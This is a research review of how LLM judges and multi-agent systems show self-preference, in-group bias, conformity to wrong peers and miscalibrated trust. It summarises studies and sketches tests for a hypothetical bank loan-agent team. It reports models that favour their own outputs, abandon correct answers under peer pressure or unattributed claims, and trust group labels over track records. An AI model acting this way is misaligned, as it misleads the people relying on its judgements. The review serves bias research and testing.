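Even harmful self-preference may not involve any favouritism. A model that couldn't solve a problem often can't tell which of two solutions is right, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong one by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If a judge chooses its own wrong answers 40% of the time and other models' wrong answers 36% of the time, only the difference of 4 percentage points can be self-preference.

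Across 37,448 comparisons, the control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the summary experiment, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 percentage points less than other models' inferior summaries, so the best-known early evidence for self-preference largely disappears. But some larger models still showed a clear bias. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 points more often than it chose other models'.

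The remaining bias could come from familiarity. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. Models rated low-perplexity text higher than human judges did, whether or not the models had written it. On this account, a model favors its own writing only because that writing is the most predictable to it.

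Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether familiarity explains self-preference by comparing outputs of similar perplexity. They used a ratio on which 1 means no self-preference. Among the most familiar outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 for coding tasks but only 1.03 for health questions. Familiarity therefore does not fully explain the bias on code, while little bias remained on health questions. On code, the ratio reached 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own.

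### Changing only the label

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times. The models then rated their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest difference, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Self-preference fell to 0.003 points once Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

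They then took selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each one "your own selection" in some runs and the work of "another language model" in others. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of who had made the selection. Six judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

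Chae and colleagues take the blind result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model had a recognisable pattern of choices and should have found its own pattern familiar. This is not very convincing, because Wataoka and colleagues' explanation concerns prose that a model finds easy to predict, and the experiment contained no prose by any of the models. The label result is stronger evidence, since familiarity cannot explain why the same selection gets a different score under a different label.

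The effect of labels varies between tasks, though. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered scores for feasibility. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics, and three of them agreed less with a statement when told they had written it. Finding no effect from labels on one task therefore does not rule out an effect on another.

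### AI-written and human-written descriptions

Models may also favour AI-written text in general, which would matter to a bakery owner who writes a loan application without AI. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave models two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would choose. The items were products, scientific papers and films. Human raters made the same choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often each chose the item with the AI-written description:

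| Item | GPT-4 description: models | GPT-4 description: people | GPT-3.5 description: models | GPT-3.5 description: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Paper | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Film | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The result for products is striking because people preferred the human descriptions. For papers and films, people often liked the AI-written text too, so some of the models' preference may reflect better writing. In a 2024 preprint of the study, also titled *AI AI Bias*, Laurito and colleagues add that an abstract's style can be legitimate evidence about a paper, since it is a sample of the paper's writing. The human comparison also had only 13 raters in total, and the models are old.

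This test is looser than one that changes only a label, because the two descriptions differ in wording and perhaps in detail. It shows that models respond to something in AI-written text, but not necessarily that they treat its author as a fellow AI. Laurito and colleagues suggest that part of the effect could come from the absence of cues about an author's social background. Presenting the same description with the label "written by a person" or "written by an AI" would help separate these explanations.

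### An agent's own answer in a debate

In a debate, an agent has to weigh its own previous answer against a peer's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, looked at cases where two agents disagreed and measured how often an agent adopted its peer's answer in the next round and how often it kept its own. The difference between these two rates has two parts:

difference = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight given to peer − weight given to self)] ÷ total

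Suppose the affordability agent has answered "reject" and its peer "approve". The agent starts with 3 units of belief in rejection and 2 in approval. It then adds 1 unit to rejection because it said "reject" itself and 4 to approval because its peer said "approve", which makes 4 for rejection and 6 for approval. The model predicts that the agent will switch 60% of the time and stay 40%, a difference of 0.2. The agent's starting beliefs contributed −0.1 to this difference and the identity of the speakers contributed 0.3.

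Choi and colleagues estimated the identity part by repeating the debate without showing which answer was whose. They tested five models on four sets of questions, and in 18 of the 20 cases the labels made agents lean toward the peer's answer. In the other two, both with Mistral-7B, agents leaned toward their own. The largest effect was for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions, where the difference fell from 0.608 to 0.024 without labels. Removing the labels also made this model 64.3% less likely to abandon a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but only 14.9% less likely to correct its own mistake. This suggests that much of its deference had been unjustified.

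The agents in each debate ran on the same model, so they had no general reason to trust the peer more than themselves. Yet most gave their own answers too little weight, while Chae and colleagues' judges were too generous to work labelled as their own. Self-preference therefore depends on the situation, and a single test is not enough to measure it. A model that overrates its own drafts may still give in too easily when a peer disagrees. Neither result shows how a model would treat its group. As Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the cue in Choi's experiment is who gave an answer, not which model family that agent belongs to.

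### Motives and other explanations

A tester treats an agent as having a motive if it tends to reach whatever conclusion serves its side or goal, even when the topic and wording change. Biased ratings can have other causes, and the tester can separate some of them by changing the conditions of the fixed-evidence test.

Group bias can also come from imitating training text. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 56 models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". The "We are" sentences were 93% more likely to be positive than the "They are" sentences, which were 115% more likely to be negative. Further training on partisan social media posts made both biases much stronger. But when the positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences were removed from those posts, a small GPT-2 model trained on the rest was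 about as biased as before the extra training, or less biased. These models were continuing text, so the bias does not require a goal.

To rule out this kind of copying, the tester can invent a dispute that no training text covers, such as which of two fictional tax forms bakeries should use. In some runs the tester tells the campaigner that form A would help its members, and in others that form B would. If the campaigner's ratings of the same evidence follow its members' interests, it isn't repeating familiar arguments. It may still have learned a general habit of taking sides from human text, but the test would show that the habit affects new topics, which is what the bank needs to know.

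The agent may also be arguing like a campaigner because the operator told it to be one. To check, the tester can keep the persona but add a sentence to the prompt saying that it should affect only tone and that the bank needs an accurate rating of the study. If the 3-point effect disappears, the agent was probably acting out the character, and the added sentence may be enough to fix the problem. If the effect remains, the persona is affecting the agent's judgement despite the instruction.

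A reasonable prior about sources is harder to distinguish from bias. In Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus's *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), changing only a job title to an AI-related one raised models' salary estimates by about 10%. A job title is real information about pay, so this increase alone doesn't prove bias. The models also overestimated salaries for AI jobs by more than for similar jobs outside AI, which is stronger evidence of bias.

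To test for bias in how an agent judges sources, the tester should reverse the report's conclusion as well as swap the team name. An agent that distrusts Team Green because of its record should discount Green's reports whether they favour approval or rejection. If it discounts them only when they favour rejection, reliability can't be the reason. The tester can also supply a record in which Green is the more accurate team, which should change a reasonable agent's ratings.

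An accurate expectation about a source can still be a bad reason to reject a claim. Germani and Spitale report that DeepSeek's reasoning model rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's written reasoning included the expectation that a Chinese person would support the One-China principle. That expectation makes the statement surprising, but it has no bearing on whether the statement is right.

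The label effect that Chae and colleagues found is also hard to defend as a reasonable prior. All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own than as another model's, and they can't all be better than average. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the largest gap between the two labels, although in the blind test it had rated its own selections 0.90 points below the other models'.

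## Testing whether agents accept false claims from their own group

To test whether an agent believes its own group too readily, experimenters ask it a question with a known answer, show it wrong answers from peers, and check whether it adopts those answers more often when the peers belong to its group.

### The three-agent test

In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues give a subject agent a persona and a multiple-choice question, which it answers alone. The subject then reads answers from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar one, and answers again. The experimenters choose the peers' answers in advance and shuffle their order. Each message contains the peer's persona and a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (A)", but gives no reasons.

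The subjects' personas come from a public collection of more than a million invented Americans. For each subject's persona, a model wrote six variants at set levels of similarity to it, from 0 ("completely unrelated") to 1 ("almost same"). Variants at 0.6 or above serve as in-group peers, and those at 0.4 or below serve as out-group peers. The persona gap is the in-group peer's similarity level minus the out-group peer's, so it ranges from 0.2 to 1.

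The test measures how often a peer's false answer becomes the subject's final answer:

in-group truth deviation rate = trials where the subject adopts the similar peer's false answer ÷ trials where the similar peer gives a false answer

The out-group truth deviation rate is the same fraction for the dissimilar peer. The tribe coefficient is the in-group rate minus the out-group rate, so it is positive if the subject accepts false claims more often from its own group.

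In the simplest version, only one peer speaks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4o adopted a lone peer's false answer 38.3% of the time when the peer was similar to it and 30.8% when the peer was dissimilar. The tribe coefficient, the difference between these rates, is 7.5 points. That is much less than the 30.8% rate for dissimilar peers, so group bias is the smaller part of the problem here.

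Lei and colleagues say these rates cover only questions that the subject first answered correctly, but their figures are inconsistent with this. A similar peer's false answer raised GPT-4o's error rate by 20.1 points, and a dissimilar peer's raised it by 14.2. If the model had first answered every question correctly, each false answer it adopted would be a new error, and the similar peer would have raised the error rate by at least 38.3 points. At least one of the measures must therefore include questions that the model also got wrong alone. The estimate of the bias changes little, since the difference between the two peers is 7.5 points in the adoption rate and 5.9 in the increase in error rate.

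The bias was larger when both peers spoke and gave different wrong answers. GPT-4o's tribe coefficient on MMLU-Pro rose from 4.3 points at the narrowest persona gap to 20.8 at the widest. Across three models and six sets of questions, all 18 coefficients were positive at the widest gap, ranging from 10.0 to 48.5. At the narrowest gap, four were negative and two were zero. The widest-gap coefficients on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, were 39.1, 43.5 and 47.8. These are all multiples of 1/23, so each probably comes from only 23 trials.

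Lei and colleagues then let one of the peers be right. GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was as follows:

| Persona gap | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60.5% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
| 0.6 | 62.0% | 65.6% | 80.8% |
| 1.0 | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |

At the narrowest gap, a correct answer helped about equally whichever peer gave it. At the widest gap, changing the similar peer's answer from wrong to right raised accuracy by 34.2 points, while the same change for the dissimilar peer raised it by 5.2. DeepSeek-V3 gained nothing from the dissimilar peer at that gap, scoring 60.2% when that peer was right and 61.5% when both were wrong. In the bank's team, an agent like this would benefit from a colleague's correction only if the colleague's persona resembled its own.

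### Hidden personas and harder questions

To check that the personas caused the difference, Lei and colleagues replaced the peers' personas with names such as "Anonymous Agent 1". The subject kept its own persona but could no longer tell which peer resembled it, and the tribe coefficient fell close to zero. This rules out the possibility that the similar peers happened to receive more plausible wrong answers. The result does little to explain why the personas matter. The subject cannot favour the similar peer when all the peers are anonymous and in random order, so the coefficient should be near zero whatever caused the bias.

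Lei and colleagues also compared the 57 subjects in MMLU. GPT-4o's tribe coefficient was higher in subjects where its accuracy was lower, with a correlation of −0.704. They conclude that the model uses identity as a shortcut when a question is hard.

A simpler explanation is that a model can show bias only when its peers can change its answer. If it answers correctly whatever they say, its coefficient is zero, even if it would favour the similar peer when uncertain. The results for whole question sets support this explanation. Each question has two wrong options and each peer gives one of them, so every error matches one of the peers. On BBQ, where GPT-4o did best, it erred in 14.5% of trials at the widest gap, and its coefficient of 12.9 means that about 94% of those errors matched the similar peer. On HLE, the hardest set, it erred in 93.1% of trials and had a coefficient of 48.3, but only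 about 76% of its errors matched the similar peer. The harder questions produced more errors but not a stronger preference for the similar peer's answer.

A tester who uses only easy loan applications will find little bias, because the agent will ignore all the other agents. The test should include some applications that the agent gets right only slightly more often than not.

### Similar or just competent?

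The subject in the three-agent test may also infer from the personas who is likely to be right. In Lei and colleagues' example prompt, the subject is a software engineer who values logic and evidence. The similar peer is a data scientist who emphasises analytical thinking, and the dissimilar peer is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. On a physics question, anyone, including another artist, might reasonably trust the data scientist.

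Testing a different agent with the same two peers can separate the effect of similarity from that of apparent competence. If an artist also follows the data scientist, the cause is apparent competence, but if the artist follows the other artist, the cause is similarity. This check is better than making the peers anonymous, because hiding a persona hides both the occupation and the similarity. Lei and colleagues tested agents with many occupations, which should cancel out some of the competence effect, but only if the dissimilar peers sounded as capable as the similar ones on average.

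Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, used personas that say much less about competence. Their agents differed only in gender or race, for example "woman" and "man" or "Black" and "White". Two agents started with opposite answers to a GPQA question, or one tried to change the other's mind about a social or political claim. The table shows how often an agent came round to its partner's position, on average over all pairs of personas and over pairs with the same persona:

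| Task and persona type | GPT-4o: all / same | Gemini 1.5 Pro: all / same | DeepSeek-V3: all / same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, gender | 85.9% / 86.3% | 56.3% / 56.5% | 54.7% / 56.9% |
| Science questions, race | 84.6% / 86.5% | 60.5% / 58.0% | 56.9% / 62.6% |
| Persuasion, gender | 68.1% / 71.8% | 43.5% / 48.8% | 72.3% / 79.8% |
| Persuasion, race | 64.0% / 69.8% | 33.7% / 46.0% | 75.9% / 79.2% |

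On science questions, sharing a persona changed agreement by an average of 1.3 points, and in one of the six cases it reduced agreement. In persuasion, it raised agreement every time, by 3.3 to 12.3 points. These figures slightly understate the effect because the baseline, the average over all pairs, includes pairs that share a persona. Even so, the effect on factual questions is far smaller than the one Lei and colleagues found at their widest gap. This suggests competence cues may account for part of their result, although a one-word persona is also a much weaker sign of similarity than a full description.

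Li and colleagues also show why a test should include every combination of personas. In the persuasion task, GPT-4o without a persona yielded to White persuaders 66.4% of the time and to Black, Hispanic and Asian persuaders at least 76.3% of the time. If a test gave every subject a Black persona, this general preference would look like loyalty to the subject's own group.

Another weakness of both experiments is that they used old models. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and Qwen3-8B, the third model in the three-agent test, is small. Chen found large differences between older and newer models in allocation tests, so these percentages may not apply to current ones. Lei and colleagues also told their subjects to answer without giving any reasoning. This fits an agent that only returns "approve" or "reject", but not one that works through the file first.

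### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

Soffer and colleagues avoided the competence problem by using labels, including colours unrelated to ability. They tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). The nine tasks ranged from a text version of Asch's lines to science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered the questions alone. In a fresh session, it then saw each question it had answered correctly, along with answers from seven peers who all gave the same wrong letter, and had to reply with only a letter.

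Without any group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials. This rose to 16.7% when the seven peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to the other group. The averages cover three kinds of label:

| Labels | In-group majority | Out-group majority |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue or Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistant or human participant | 17.4% | 11.8% |
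| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Models became less likely to accept false claims from outsiders by a larger margin than they became more likely to accept them from insiders, especially when the groups were named by colour. A model in Group Blue was almost four times as likely to accept a false claim from seven Blue peers as from seven Green ones. Swapping the colours changed the results by less than one point, so a preference for blue does not explain the difference.

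The result for model families is less certain. The increase with an in-group majority was not statistically significant, because Llama-3.2-3B conformed less under every kind of label. Soffer and colleagues report a clear effect when they leave this model out, but they made that choice after seeing its results. Because the out-group was always GPT, the lower conformity to it could reflect something the models associate with GPT in particular, and the experiment can't show how a Qwen agent would treat a Llama agent.

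Human out-groups were the exception. Models conformed to seven humans 11.8% of the time, which did not differ significantly from the 13.3% without labels. One possible explanation is that training teaches models to defer to people. Soffer and colleagues also suggest that the models may have assumed the unlabelled peers were human. The prompt described them as participants in a study, which usually means people. If the models did assume this, they believed they were responding to humans in both conditions, and similar rates would be expected.

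That possibility matters for the other labels too, because the 13.3% baseline may not be neutral. Comparing the labelled majorities with each other avoids this problem. On average, the models followed in-group majorities 9.1 percentage points more often than out-group ones. They also followed AI majorities 5.6 points more often than human ones, even if they followed human majorities about as often as unlabelled ones. Both differences are highly significant.

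Soffer and colleagues describe the effect as much smaller than in people, but they compare the models with the students in Abrams's experiment who answered aloud. The models' situation was closer to that of the students who answered in writing, whose conformity to the two groups differed by only 7 percentage points (33% against 26%). The models' group bias is about as large as that of these students. The human figures come from 50 students and a different task, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

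### When a correct ally makes things worse

In the next experiment, one of the seven peers gave the correct answer and the other six gave the same wrong one. The ally's group turned out to matter as much as its answer:

| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's own group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Out-group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

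When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, a correct outsider raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. The models gave the wrong answer more often even though fewer peers supported it. The effect was strongest with colours, where conformity rose from 16.4% to 22.5%. A correct human among six wrong AIs raised conformity less, from 17.4% to 20.0%, and this change only just reached significance.

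One possible explanation is that the outsider's disagreement links each answer to a colour. When all seven peers are Blue and agree, their colour doesn't help the model choose between answers. Once a Green peer disagrees, a model that leans toward Blue can choose the answer the Blue peers gave. This would also explain why an ally from the model's own group reduced conformity to an out-group majority from 7.6% to 5.2%.

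Part of the problem is that a lone ally made little difference even without labels. On average, conformity was 14.1% with one ally and 13.3% with none. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less when they had an ally, while five of the smaller ones conformed more. The two smallest models barely changed until the correct peers were close to a majority, conforming in 27.8% of trials with no ally, 25.2% with two and 3.5% with four. These two models seem to have followed whichever answer had more support.

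So at the bank, a dissenter's effect depends on its label. Suppose the income and credit agents, both Blue, have misread the insurance payout as earnings, and the Green fraud agent points out the mistake. The Blue affordability agent might be more likely to approve the loan than if the fraud agent had said nothing. The experiment used six wrong peers rather than two, and the ally answered with only a letter, so a fraud agent that quoted the tax return would probably do better. The bank can test the label's effect by running the same case with the fraud agent labelled Blue.

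### Why distrust is not fact-checking

The models accepted fewer falsehoods from out-group majorities because of the group label, which was the only difference between the two conditions. A model that checked each answer would have done equally well against both groups.

The majority is always wrong in this design, so an agent that distrusts it looks accurate. Distrust does harm when the out-group is right, but the design can't measure that harm because it drops every question the model got wrong on its own, which leaves peers no mistakes to correct.

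Suppose the affordability agent and the Green agents disagree on 80 files, and Green is right about 60 of them. Without labels, the agent accepts Green's view half the time, whether Green is right or wrong, so it makes 30 corrections and 10 new mistakes. With labels, it accepts Green's view a quarter of the time, and makes 15 corrections and 5 new mistakes. Its distrust of Green prevents 5 mistakes but also prevents 15 corrections, a loss that would not show up in a test where Green was always wrong.

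The three-agent test shows that this harm occurs, because it includes outsiders who are correct. GPT-4o was right 58.0% of the time when a very dissimilar peer gave the correct answer and a very similar peer gave a false one, and 87.0% of the time when the peers' answers were swapped. An agent that judged answers on their merits would have scored about the same in both cases.

### Are agents easier to mislead than to correct?

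If agents accept falsehoods more readily than corrections, talking to peers could make a team's answers worse even without group labels. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested this in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* with four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 2,500 questions. Each model answered a question alone, read short messages from six named peers, and answered again. The researchers called a change from right to wrong a harmful revision and a change from wrong to right a beneficial one.

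The baseline was a mixed group of six peers, in which three gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Harmful revisions rose from 15.6% with this group to 62.9% when all six peers agreed on the same wrong answer. Beneficial revisions rose from 32.7% to 51.5% when all six were correct. The paper's title is based on these increases of 47.3 and 18.8 percentage points.

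The models differed a great deal. The figures below show the change from mixed to unanimous peers:

| Model | Harmful revisions, wrong peers | Beneficial revisions, correct peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |

Qwen adopted almost anything its peers agreed on, right or wrong, while Gemma rarely changed its position. Correct peers affected Mistral more than wrong ones did (15.5 points against 9.6).

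Qu and colleagues offer two explanations for the overall asymmetry. The questions that a model gets wrong alone are probably harder, and the peers gave answers without reasons, which may create doubt without teaching a model how to solve a problem. The baseline is another, probably more important, reason. The correct answer already had three votes in the mixed group, more than any other answer, so the models had made many of their corrections before the peers became unanimous. Qwen was already correcting 55.6% of its mistakes, so it could improve by at most 44.4 percentage points.

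A later experiment provides a fairer baseline. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, used the same questions with six models, including the same four, and also recorded what happened when they simply asked a model to check its answer:

| Condition | Right answer abandoned | Wrong answer corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked to check its answer | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six named peers agree | 66.8% | 63.4% |
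| Increase | 56.5 points | 55.8 points |

By this measure, these models were about as easy to correct as to mislead. The gap between the two that Qu and colleagues found seems to come mostly from their choice of baseline.

Wrong peers can still do more harm in total than right peers do good, because a good agent has more right answers to lose than mistakes to fix. Suppose the affordability agent is right about 80 of 100 files. At these rates, peers who were unanimously wrong about every file would make it abandon about 53 right answers, while peers who were always right would fix only about 13 of its 20 mistakes. Competent peers should seldom be unanimously wrong, but agents that run on the same model or read the same faulty summary can be. Wrong peers also make mistakes more uniform, and members who share a mistake can outvote a correct one. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, models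 that started with a wrong answer ended up with the peers' wrong answer 56.8% of the time.

### How much depends on the peers at all

Hu and Qu mainly wanted to see what happens without any peers. They replaced the peers' messages with the sentence "The answer is B", repeated six times with no speaker. The models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers, almost exactly as many as with named peers. When each line began with a label such as "Person 1", they abandoned 57.4%.

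The models abandoned 67.7% of their right answers even when the sentences appeared inside a corrupted log. This suggests they weren't complying only because they read an unattributed sentence as the user's own claim. They abandoned just 15.2% when the sentence named an option that didn't exist, so the prompt generally had to offer an answer they could choose.

A high conformity rate is limited evidence of group bias, because an affordability agent that accepts a false income figure from a Blue colleague might have accepted the same figure from an unsigned note. The comparison between Blue and Green is still valid, since the text is identical and only the label differs. But removing every label would remove only the difference between the groups, and the bank's agents could still accept false figures from both.

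The overall rates also depend heavily on the test. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers when Qu and colleagues showed it wrong answers from six peers, but conformed in no more than 16.9% of trials when Soffer and colleagues showed it wrong answers from seven. The tasks overlapped only partly. Qu and colleagues also kept the model's first answer in the conversation and asked it to reconsider, while Soffer and colleagues started a new session. Asking again may itself suggest that the first answer was wrong. A tester should therefore present peers' answers the same way the real system does, including whether the agent has already given its own answer.

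For the bank, a full version of the test would use files that the affordability agent gets right when working alone and files that it gets wrong. On each file, the agent would see a correct message in some runs and a false one in others, and each message would come from Blue in some runs and from Green in others. The tester would also ask the agent to check its answer without showing it any message. Hu and Qu recommend separately measuring how often the agent changes its answer in this case, because an agent that does so whenever it is asked to check will seem to be following its peers.

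## Testing how agents decide whom to trust

An agent trusts a peer when it acts on the peer's claim without checking it. This trust is warranted if it is based on how often the peer has been right, rather than on a label, a persona or a friendly history. In most tests with false claims, the peers are strangers, so the tests can't show whether an agent would keep believing its own group after seeing that the group is often wrong.

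### Varying the record and the relationship separately

Suppose the bank's affordability agent has to take an income figure from a peer and can't see the tax return. Its log lists the peer's last 20 figures and shows which ones an auditor confirmed. The tester writes one log with 18 correct figures and another with 10, and pairs each with a Blue label in some runs and a Green label in others. The share of new figures that the agent accepts might be:

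| Peer's record | Blue peer | Green peer |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 correct | 90% | 60% |
| 10 of 20 correct | 65% | 35% |

The better record raises acceptance by 25 points and the Blue label raises it by 30. This agent uses the record, but it still accepts input from a Blue peer with 50% accuracy more often than from a Green peer with 90% accuracy.

To test the effect of a friendly history, the tester removes the labels and changes the tone of the log. In one version the peer thanks the agent and replies promptly, and in the other it is curt and slow. The peer's figures are right equally often in both.

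Past agreement is a poor substitute for friendliness in this test because it is also evidence of accuracy. If the affordability agent is right 80% of the time, a peer that has always agreed with it has also been right 80% of the time, while a peer that has always disagreed has been right at most 20% of the time, so it is sensible for the agent to trust the first peer more. The tester can separate agreement from accuracy by marking past answers as right or wrong and having the friendly peer also agree with the agent's mistakes.

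### Do agents use the record?

Some small models barely use a peer's track record. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B a log of five rounds in which one peer had always been right and the other always wrong. They trained the models to answer maths and programming questions with both peers' answers in view, then swapped the peers' reliability without warning. A model that relied on the log should have followed the peer that was now wrong.

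The swap made little difference, especially when the peers also gave their reasoning. Qwen's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 81.1% on maths and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on programming. The maths percentages are all multiples of 1/37, so Qwen probably went from 32 correct maths answers to 30.

Ignoring the record can do harm because the models don't seem to check the peers' reasoning for themselves. When both peers were wrong, Qwen's maths accuracy dropped to 48.7%, below the 64.9% of a version that had trained and worked without peers. The record may also have been hard to use, since it held the peers' past answers but not the correct ones. Even so, when the untrained Qwen model had to assess the peers from the record before seeing the new question, it improved from 50.0% to 75.7% on programming questions, with only the peers' answers in view. So it could use the record, at least in part, but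 didn't do so unprompted.

Newer models do better when told what each peer's record implies. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios with three decisions each, such as whether to delegate a job, check a partner's work or take it over. Each scenario includes how reliable the partner may be and what each action costs. An action's expected total cost is its cost now plus the expected cost of the best decisions afterwards, and the right amount of trust is the amount that minimizes this total.

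GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 81.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 62.3% and Qwen3.8 27B in 56.5%. The most common mistake was checking too often. In 32 scenarios the best first move was to skip a check, but Gemini bought one in 26 of them and Sonnet in 29. In one case, six of the seven models bought a check that cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

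A test that checks only whether trust rises and falls with the evidence would miss this. Chu and Huang also showed the models 36 pairs of histories that differed in what the partner had done. In every pair, Sonnet changed or kept its decision as it should have, but both decisions were correct in only 86.1% of pairs. When choosing a contract, for example, it should have kept the basic one after a success and moved to performance pay after a failure. Instead, it chose performance pay after the success and a still more protective contract after the failure.

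These scenarios contain no group labels, so they don't show whether the same models would follow a record that conflicted with a label. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did not follow such a record in Chen's allocation tests.

### Friendly histories in a quiz contest

The KAIROS test simulates a quiz contest to measure how past agreement affects trust. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) first had each model answer the questions alone. They then invented four earlier rounds that showed the model's answers next to those of three to six peers. Rapport is the share of these rounds in which the peers agreed with the model, from 0% to 100%. In the current round, each peer either repeats the model's own answer or gives a different one, which may be right or wrong.

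Rapport changed what Qwen2.5-14B did with its peers' answers:

| Situation | What the table counts | Rapport 0% | Rapport 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, peers agree | Keeps right answer | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Model right, peers give a plausible wrong answer | Keeps right answer | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Model right, peers give an implausible wrong answer | Keeps right answer | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Model wrong, peers repeat its mistake | Corrects itself | 9.2% | 2.9% |
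| Model wrong, peers give the right answer | Corrects itself | 67.1% | 72.5% |

Full rapport made the model 5.4 points more likely to accept a correction, but also 13.5 points more likely to abandon a right answer for a plausible wrong one and 22.4 points more likely to abandon it for an implausible one (the option the model had rated least likely). Without rapport, the model switched to implausible answers less often than to plausible ones, but with full rapport it switched to them slightly more often. The content of the peers' answers seems to have had less influence on the model when the peers were friendly.

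Part of this trust is warranted, because rapport in KAIROS consists entirely of peers agreeing with the model. On its own, Qwen2.5-14B answers about 65% of the questions correctly, so peers that always agreed with it would have been right about 65% of the time, and peers that never agreed would have been right at most 35% of the time. KAIROS therefore can't show how much of the effect is bias. Its published procedure also sets the same rapport level for all the peers in a contest, so the model never has to choose between a friendly peer and an unfriendly one.

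The effect of model size depends on the range of sizes. These are the accuracies of the five models in the 2025 version before any extra training, as simple averages over four types of question:

| Model | Alone | With peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.9% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.1% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 54.8% |

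The smallest models lost the least accuracy. The peers in KAIROS are right only about a third of the time, however good the model is, so a stronger model has more right answers to lose by adopting theirs. The smallest models weren't necessarily better at resisting bad answers. Song and colleagues report that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model kept 74% of its right answers on average, while the 3-billion one kept only 67%.

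*Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that larger models resist social influence better. That version also covers models with more than 32 billion parameters. Both results can be true if vulnerability rises with model size up to a point and then falls. In that case, a bank that runs its agents on mid-sized open models to save money could be using some of the most vulnerable ones.

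### Personas that agents trust less

A persona can affect trust even when the peer has no record and belongs to no group of the agent's. Li and colleagues measured this by pairing an agent that had a gender or race persona with an agent that had none. They defined two quantities for each persona:

trustworthiness = share of cases in which the agent without a persona gives up its position for that of the agent with the persona

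insistence = 1 − share of cases in which the agent with the persona gives up its position

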